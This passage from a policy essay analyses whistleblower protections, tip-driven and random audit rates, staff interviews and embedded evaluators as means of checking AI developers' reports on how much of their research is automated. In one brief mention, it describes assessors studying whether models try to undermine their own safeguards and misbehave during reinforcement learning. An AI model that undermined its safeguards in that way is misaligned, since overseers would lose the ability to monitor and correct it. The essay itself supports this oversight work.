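Compensation after several years also comes too late for many people. Ganz and Koch want courts to be able to order temporary relief, such as reinstating the employee, as soon as there is reasonable cause to think that the employer retaliated. They would apply the same standard to foreign staff, who can lose their right to remain in the United States if they lose their job. An informant could stay in the country while she pursued her claim if there were reasonable cause to believe her report. This could matter a lot because the industry employs so many foreign researchers, and it would cost the developer nothing.

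### Outside testers, and staff who report as part of the job

Grassley's bill covers current and former employees and contractors, but not unpaid researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour. A developer can't fire these researchers, but it can close their accounts. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC has long paid outsiders for tips, so an AI law that left them out would be a step backwards.

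Paid evaluators could have a similar problem. The bill defines an employer partly as someone who pays a person for work. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic but draws a salary from a separate nonprofit might therefore have no claim against Anthropic if it ended her access after she gave a tip. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting both outside assessors and the people they employ. They also suggest writing "persons" rather than "individuals", so that the evaluating organisation could bring its own claim. That seems wise, because a developer that wants to punish an inconvenient evaluator is more likely to drop the whole organisation than to single out one employee.

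Developers can fairly object that they let outside evaluators in voluntarily, and may let fewer in if ending an evaluator's access could lead to a lawsuit. The law could reduce this risk by letting contracts expire on a preset date and treating only earlier termination as possible retaliation. Where a regulator requires outside evaluation, developers could not choose whether to let evaluators in.

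The data scientists who compile the figure have the best evidence of errors, but they could lose whistleblower protection because finding errors is their job. If one of them tells her manager that the draft report should read 40%, she is carrying out her ordinary duties. Employers sometimes argue that such remarks, known as duty speech, don't count as whistleblowing, and courts in some states may agree. Ganz and Koch would protect duty speech explicitly.

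The law should also protect people whom the developer only suspects of reporting. If ten employees know the true figure and one sends an anonymous tip, managers may guess wrongly and punish someone else. Ganz and Koch would cover anyone whom an employer believes to be a whistleblower. A regulator can make guessing harder by requesting the same records from all ten developers at once, so that the request doesn't reveal the tip.

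### Handling trade secrets

An informant has to show a regulator material that would be useful to competitors. A list of work items, for example, might reveal which training methods a developer has abandoned and which it is pursuing. Federal trade-secret law already gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. This protects an employee who reports a false figure only if the figure broke a law, which is another reason to put developers' reporting duty into law first.

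The regulator can limit what leaves the company. An insider could give her lawyer the name and location of the rating file instead of copying it. The regulator could then use its own powers to demand the file, read it on a secure machine, and keep only the ratings and the resulting percentage. It would never need the model's weights or code. If the insider had reason to think managers would delete the file before the regulator obtained it, she should be free to copy it, but no more than the case requires.

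Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff pass secrets to competitors. They defend Grassley's bill by arguing that it protects only reports made inside the company or to government officials, not leaks to the press. Employers might answer that officials leak too, or later take jobs with a rival. Strict confidentiality rules and a ban on officials moving straight to another developer would reduce that risk, but would also make it harder for the regulator to hire people who understand the evidence.

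Even whistleblower advocates seem unsure about going public. AIWI's proposed amendments would protect public disclosure if reporting to the company or the authorities had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch, who helped write those amendments, advise against this in their guide because it has no precedent in the United States. Their more cautious advice seems right for a false automation figure, because the regulator can correct the number without anyone publishing the file, and a right to sue would do more for an insider whose tip goes nowhere.

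Some employers will also worry that a worker who expects to be fired could send a tip to protect her job. Ganz and Koch's proposal would make this more tempting, because it would protect informants whatever their motive and require a losing employer to pay the worker's legal fees, but never require a losing worker to pay the employer's. A motive test would be worse, since a developer could search any employee's messages for signs of resentment, and a rating file can be accurate even if the person who reports it holds a grudge. An employer that records performance problems as they arise can usually show that they came before the tip. But it will sometimes have to keep a poor employee for a few more months, or pay a lawyer to defend a fair dismissal.

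## What an absence of tips proves, and how many audits are still needed

Most automation reports will draw no tips, however well the law pays and protects informants. When a regulator receives no tips about a report, the developer may be honest, or its staff may know the report is false and be afraid to say so. The regulator has to decide how far to trust such reports and how many to audit.

### When silence is evidence

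Silence counts in a developer's favour only if a false report would probably have drawn a tip. Suppose that one report in five is false, that ten employees know the true figure, and that nobody sends a mistaken tip. If *t* is the chance that at least one insider reports a false figure, the chance that a report with no tip against it is false is

0.2 × (1 − *t*) / (0.2 × (1 − *t*) + 0.8).

If each of the ten has a 20% chance of reporting a lie, independently of the others, all ten keep quiet about only 11% of lies. Silence then lowers the probability that the report is false from 20% to 2.6%. If each has a 5% chance, all ten keep quiet about 60% of lies, and silence lowers the probability only to 13%. If each has a 3% chance, the probability is still 16%, so the regulator learns very little from silence.

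An employer may also have frightened or paid off the whole group. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it has silenced everyone, and that otherwise each insider has a 20% chance of reporting a false disclosure. A disclosure that draws no tip then has an 8.6% chance of being false. More witnesses would barely help, because a silenced group sends no tips whatever its size. Even with an unlimited number of informed staff, the chance could not fall below 7%.

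Several quarters without tips can mislead a regulator, because the developer may have silenced its staff. Suppose a developer either lies every quarter or never lies. If its staff were free to speak, four quarters without a tip would cut the chance that it lies to about one in 30,000. If there is a 30% chance that it has silenced them all year, the chance that it lies is still 7% after those four quarters. A year without tips is therefore a poor reason to cut the audit budget.

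The 30% may also be too low for the developers that matter most, the ones that plan to lie. They would probably start by silencing their staff about the figure, which an honest developer has little reason to do. If 80% of lying developers had silenced their staff, a report without a tip would still be false 17% of the time.

Fear of retaliation has suppressed complaints in other systems. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, cite a study which found that 99.1% of eBay feedback was positive, and they attribute this to fear of retaliation. They also cite Kenyan communities that suffered from corruption in a World Bank project but apparently didn't report it, for fear of losing later projects. In both cases, someone who counted complaints would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong.

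### Why auditing only after tips can stop the tips

Auditing only the reports that draw a tip would save money, but it can fail. Chassang and Padró i Miquel explain why, using a model with an authority, a possible wrongdoer and an informant. The model can also be applied to automation reports.

1. The regulator announces how often it will audit a report after a tip, and how often without one.
2. The developer decides whether to lie, and threatens the insider with some harm if an audit comes.
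3. The insider, who knows whether the report is false, decides whether to send a tip.
4. The regulator audits at the rates it announced. If an audit comes, the developer carries out its threat.

If the regulator audits only after tips, every audit proves that somebody talked, even though the developer never sees the tip. The developer can then threaten to ruin the insider if an audit comes. The insider keeps quiet, so no audit comes and the developer never has to carry out the threat. In the model, everyone who gains from breaking the rule breaks it and nobody complains, so the regulator receives no tips, just as it would if every developer were honest.

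Auditing some reports without a tip weakens the developer's threat of punishment. An insider who keeps quiet may be punished anyway, so silence protects her less. The developer also sometimes has to punish an employee who did what it wanted, and it may then lose a good researcher and face a lawsuit.

Let *b* be the chance of an audit after a tip and *a* the base audit rate. Suppose that an audit is worth *V* to the insider if she sent the tip and nothing if she didn't, and that the developer threatens her with a harm of *r*. She reports when

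*r* ≤ *V* × *b* / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose *V* is $12 million. If the regulator audits only after tips, a threat of just over $12 million silences her. If it audits 40% of reports with a tip and 10% of those without, the threat has to exceed $16 million. If it raises the 10% to 20%, the threat has to exceed $24 million. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so auditing 80% and 20% protects her as well as auditing 40% and 10%.

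The base rate needed depends mainly on how much the employer loses by retaliating. In one of the paper's illustrations, the wrongdoer gains 5 units from breaking the rule, loses 10 if the authority steps in, and loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to the informant. The equations imply that the authority should step in after half of all complaints and in about 5% of the other cases. If he lost 2 per unit of harm instead of 20, the 5% base rate would have to rise to about 22%. Laws that make employers lose more by retaliating therefore also reduce the number of audits needed.

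The model puts no limit on the harm a wrongdoer can threaten. This overstates the problem for a generous award programme, because a developer can't take more from an engineer than she has. If she could lose $2 million and expects $12 million from an audit, the threat fails even when the regulator audits only after tips. It would work on a senior researcher with $100 million to lose, or on anyone under a law that caps fines at $1 million. Chassang and Padró i Miquel deliberately leave aside the design of large cash awards, such as the SEC's.

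Such threats also weaken Givati's case for using rewards rather than investigators when false tips are rare. In his model, the employer does not respond to the regulator's policy by changing how much an informant stands to lose by reporting. If the employer can do that, a scheme without audits can fail even if nobody sends a false tip.

A change in British accounting supervision fits the theory. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of listed companies, investigated only after a credible complaint, and it received about four complaints a year. It then began to review 180 to 270 sets of accounts a year without waiting for complaints, and from 2005 to 2011 it received about 50 complaints a year. The person best placed to complain about a company's accounts is often its own auditor, who would lose the client if the company guessed the source. After the change,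 the auditor could plausibly say the review was routine.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote. Complaints could also have risen because European accounting standards were changing over the same years, or because the panel became better known as it visibly reviewed hundreds of accounts.

### How many audits, and what they cost

The paper's rule of thumb is to bring the two audit rates close enough together that insiders complain, then raise both in the same proportion until complaints fall. Insiders respond only to the ratio between the two rates, so raising both doesn't deter them from complaining, but a developer that keeps lying faces more audits.

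Take a regulator that audits 40% of reports with a tip and 10% of those without. A false report's chance of an audit is

*p* = *t* × 0.4 + (1 − *t*) × 0.1.

If each of ten insiders has a 20% chance of reporting a lie, *t* is 89% and *p* is 37%. The regulator audits about six of its forty reports a year. If it chose the same number at random, it would audit 15% of false reports. With a $400 million sanction and audits that always find the truth, a lie costs the developer an average of $147 million under the combined scheme and $61 million under random audits, so only the combined scheme would make a lie that gains $100 million unprofitable on average.

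About 47% of these audits would follow a tip, so an outsider who heard about an audit could not tell whether there had been a tip. But a developer that lied would put the chance of a tip at 97%, because it knows that its figure is false and that ten people could have reported it.

The developer could not tell which of the ten employees sent the tip. An audit would raise its suspicion of any one of them only from 20% to 22%, so each is protected mostly by the other nine. If only one employee knew the truth, an audit would raise the developer's suspicion of that employee to 50%, or to 100% without the base audits. Base audits therefore protect informants most when very few people know the true figure.

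The developer could threaten all ten at once, for instance by excluding the whole team from the next share sale if there is an audit. Each employee's decision then depends on how much her own tip would raise the chance of an audit. If she expects each of her nine colleagues to report with a probability of 20%, her tip raises that chance only from 36% to 40%, and she may as well send it. If she expects all of them to keep quiet, her tip raises it from 10% to 40%. Employees who expect each other to stay silent can therefore all stay silent. The paper's main results still hold with several informants, but they depend on the assumption that the wrongdoer gets whichever outcome suits him best. A regulator could counter this by publishing how many tips it receives across the whole industry.

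If an audit costs $2 million, the six audits cost about $12 million a year. Auditing all forty reports would cost $80 million, but a regulator that only wants to make this lie unprofitable could audit ten at random for $20 million, which would bring the chance of detection to 25%, the break-even point. Compared with ten random audits, using tips saves about $8 million a year and raises the chance of detection to 37%.

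The $2 million figure is a guess, and a shortage of specialists may limit audits more than money does. If an audit takes two person-years, forty audits a year would need 80 specialists, and six would need about 12. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a field of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that are still working out who will pay them. Hiring 12 people who can read a developer's research logs seems possible, but hiring 80 might take everyone in the field.

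The result also depends on assumptions that no one has tested for AI developers. The table keeps the audit rates at 40% and 10% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that a report without a tip is false | Audits a year | False reports audited | Average fine for a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten insiders, each reporting with a probability of 20% | 2.6% | 6.1 | 37% | $147 million |
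| Each reports with a probability of 5% | 13% | 5.0 | 22% | $88 million |
| Each reports with a probability of 3% | 16% | 4.6 | 18% | $72 million |
| Only three insiders know | 11% | 5.2 | 25% | $99 million |
| 30% chance that the developer has silenced everyone | 8.6% | 5.5 | 29% | $115 million |
| 30% of honest reports also draw a tip | 3.7% | 9.0 | 37% | $147 million |

Lying is profitable whenever the average fine is below $100 million, so these rates won't deter it if insiders are timid or few. In that case, the regulator could follow the rule and double both rates. If each insider had a 5% chance of reporting, the regulator would then audit 44% of false reports for about $20 million a year, the same cost as the ten random audits that reach only 25%.

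The row with the 30% chance of silencing looks better than it is because its 29% averages the 37% faced by a developer whose staff can speak and the 10% faced by one whose staff can't. The second developer knows its staff can't speak, so it expects a fine of $40 million for a lie worth $100 million. Larger awards won't deter it if nobody dares to claim one. Only a base rate above 25% or a larger sanction would.

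A regulator would also struggle to explain why it had ignored 60% of its tips, especially if one came with the internal rating file. Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that this would look suspect and suggest that a government could act on every complaint. To keep the same ratio between audit rates for reports with and without tips, it would then have to audit a quarter of those without. The total would be about 15 audits a year, which would cost $31 million. The regulator would audit 92% of false reports, and even a developer that had silenced everyone would only break even by lying. This looks like the better design for AI, where a missed lie could be dangerous and $31 million is about $3 million per developer.

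The paper describes another way to hide tips, in which the informant privately chooses between two lotteries. Choosing the first registers a complaint and triggers an audit 40% of the time, while the second triggers one 10% of the time. The authority records only whether an audit was triggered, so even its own staff don't know who complained, but they can still work out how common complaints are. If 19% of reports ended in an audit, for example, about 30% must have drawn a complaint. The method suits surveys of citizens better than a paid scheme, because a regulator that pays an award has to know who earned it.

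### What a change in the number of tips can show

Tips received under a single pair of audit rates can't show how common lying is. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that any number of complaints is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing if the authority knows nothing about how frightened or malicious the informants are. The 2.6% above depends on an assumed willingness to report, which the tips can't confirm.

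The regulator can learn more by changing the rates. Suppose it doubles both, from 20% and 5% to 40% and 10%, and the share of reports with a tip falls from 18% to 8%. The ratio between the rates is the same, so insiders at a developer that behaves as before have no reason to change what they say, and the fall must come from developers that stopped lying. In the model, the share of false reports must have dropped by at least ten percentage points, which means at least 10% of reports were false before the change.

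A regulator could also look for hidden lies directly by raising only the base rate, say from 10% to 20%. Insiders who had been afraid to speak would then have better cover. If the share of reports with a tip jumps from 5% to 15% before developers can react, at least one report in ten was false but had drawn no tip. The regulator would ideally announce the higher rate just after a quarter's reports arrive, when developers can no longer change them. Developers could still make new threats, and the test assumes that nobody sends malicious tips.

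The published version of *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) presents this kind of evaluation as feasible even when the authority knows very little about the people involved, but the evaluation needs a large population. With forty reports a year, a fall in the share with tips from 18% to 8% is a drop from seven reports to three, which could easily happen by chance. A regulator of ten developers would need several years of steady rates before it could learn much, and the developers and their models would change in the meantime.

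Raising the base rate can backfire if audits hurt honest developers. A higher base rate doesn't affect a liar whose staff already report it, but it subjects an honest developer to more audits and so gives it less reason to stay honest. The effect is probably small here. If an audit costs an honest developer $5 million in lost staff time, raising the base rate from 10% to 25% costs it $750,000 per report on average, compared with a $100 million gain from lying. The effect would be larger if auditors leaked trade secrets.

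### Asking the staff in private

A regulator can seek information from insiders without waiting for them to come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer or state under inspection should regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the inspectors, where each can talk in private. Encrypted messages don't protect an employee whose employer films the office or controls her computer. Many employees go, so a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant, and all visits last equally long so that nobody draws attention by talking for longer.

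An engineer who has never seen the automation report can't know that it is false. Inspectors could use a supervised computer, with a screen only she can see, to show her the parts that concern her own work. For the sample duty, they could show her the ratings of the work items she handled and ask whether people really made more than two corrections. Answers from fifty engineers would be useful evidence even if none of them knew the company-wide figure.

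The developer could send impostors or hold back the people who know most. Baker and colleagues would check the people it sends against publication records and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require. Both sides would also agree in advance on what the inspectors may ask, so that employees can tell the developer if an inspector tries to learn trade secrets.

Large companies couldn't send everyone to be interviewed, but they wouldn't need to. The GPT-4 and Gemini papers list 287 and 1,254 contributors. If each of the ten developers sent 50 people a quarter for two hours each, the interviews would take 4,000 hours a year, which is a little more than two full-time interviewers could do. If the visits raised each insider's chance of reporting a lie from 5% to 20%, the chance that a disclosure was false despite no tips would be 2.6% instead of 13%. Nobody has tried this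 with AI staff, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and inspectors' interviews with AI staff as feasible within a year. The interviews would be held on neutral ground, with safety guarantees for participants. Meeting in private protects the conversation, but if an audit follows soon afterwards, the developer may still conclude that someone talked, so the regulator also needs its base audits.

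International inspectors may be able to conceal an informant's role without random audits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let them inspect suspected sites after credible information about dangerous AI work. That information could come from an informant or from a country's own surveillance, so the inspected state could not be sure which had prompted the inspection. A domestic regulator has to create the same doubt with random audits, because satellites cannot show how much of a developer's research is done by AI.

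### The audits that developers already face

Illinois has passed the first US law that requires outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor must have expertise in AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also requires conflict-of-interest checks and publication of the audit report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

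The auditor would check whether a developer follows its legal duties, not how much of its research AI does. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act and of the internal controls that support it, while DLA Piper (2026) ties the audit to the section on developers' safety frameworks. Those frameworks must cover risks from using models internally (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), so an auditor may see some of the relevant records. But the Act's penalties have the same caps as New York's, which are far too low to deter a lie worth $100 million.

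An annual audit could still provide much of the checking needed if a law required it to cover automation reports. If the auditor checked one of the developer's four quarterly reports, drawn at random after all four had been filed, the base audit rate would be 25%, the level at which a $400 million sanction makes lying unprofitable. A scheduled audit would also help hide a tip, because the auditor would be coming anyway and a close look at the tipped quarter would not reveal that anyone had informed. The drawbacks are a delay of up to a year and that, in Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. A regulator would have to choose the auditor itself before passing on an informant's evidence.

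At the federal level, companies have only made promises. In September 2026, six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators work without uniform rules, face possible conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess.

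The companies have also promised something closer to an audit of daily work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally. Such tests also miss research automation, since a finished model doesn't show who did the research behind it. An evaluator who works inside the company with an employee's access could read the records of that research. Anthropic has offered such access and named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

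OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and monitoring systems.

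None of the four assessors will check how much of its research OpenAI has automated. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and that they have no access to Slack. He still welcomes the pilots because the assessors are credible and no law forced OpenAI to admit them.

The terms would also make the assessors a poor channel for insiders' reports. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Asking for confirmation means revealing what Apollo heard, and OpenAI could probably work out who said it. Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something,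 so readers would at least know that information is missing.

Other terms under discussion could make private conversation impossible. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures to prevent leaks may include having a lab's employees watch the embedded teams work. Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

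Staff have reason to be careful even without an observer in the room. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones. OpenAI disputes his account. If he is right, an evaluator who hears no complaints from OpenAI staff should conclude very little from that.

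Evaluators can also end up relying on what the company tells them. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. An audit of an automation report can't work this way, because it would check one self-report against another. The auditor needs the work items and ratings themselves, and the legal power to demand them.

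### What rewards cost that audits do not

Paid reporting looks cheap in a regulator's budget, which leaves out its effects inside the company. If reporting a colleague's remark could earn someone $40 million, employees may say less in meetings and write less down. They may also stop raising errors internally. In Iwasaki's model, the best award balances that loss of internal reporting against the violations that outside tips deter.

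A small loss of openness could cancel the saving on audits. Suppose the ten developers each employ 1,000 researchers, at a total cost of $1 million per person per year. If caution made the researchers 1% less productive, the loss would be $100 million a year, more than the $68 million that the six-audit scheme saves compared with auditing every report. The actual loss could be far smaller, because most researchers never discuss the automation report and these companies already guard their secrets closely.

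Employers may also change whom they hire. In De Mot's model, an employer may turn down a productive worker for fear that the worker will later report it. An AI developer could also replace the team that compiles the figure with its own models, which would remove the witnesses the award was meant to attract. Random audits give it no reason to do this, because an auditor reads the same records whoever compiled them.

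Audits have drawbacks too. Staff will write more carefully if they know an inspector may read their messages, and every auditor who learns a developer's methods could leak them to a rival. Honest developers bear most of this burden. In the six-audit scheme, about three of the six audits each year would examine a truthful report.
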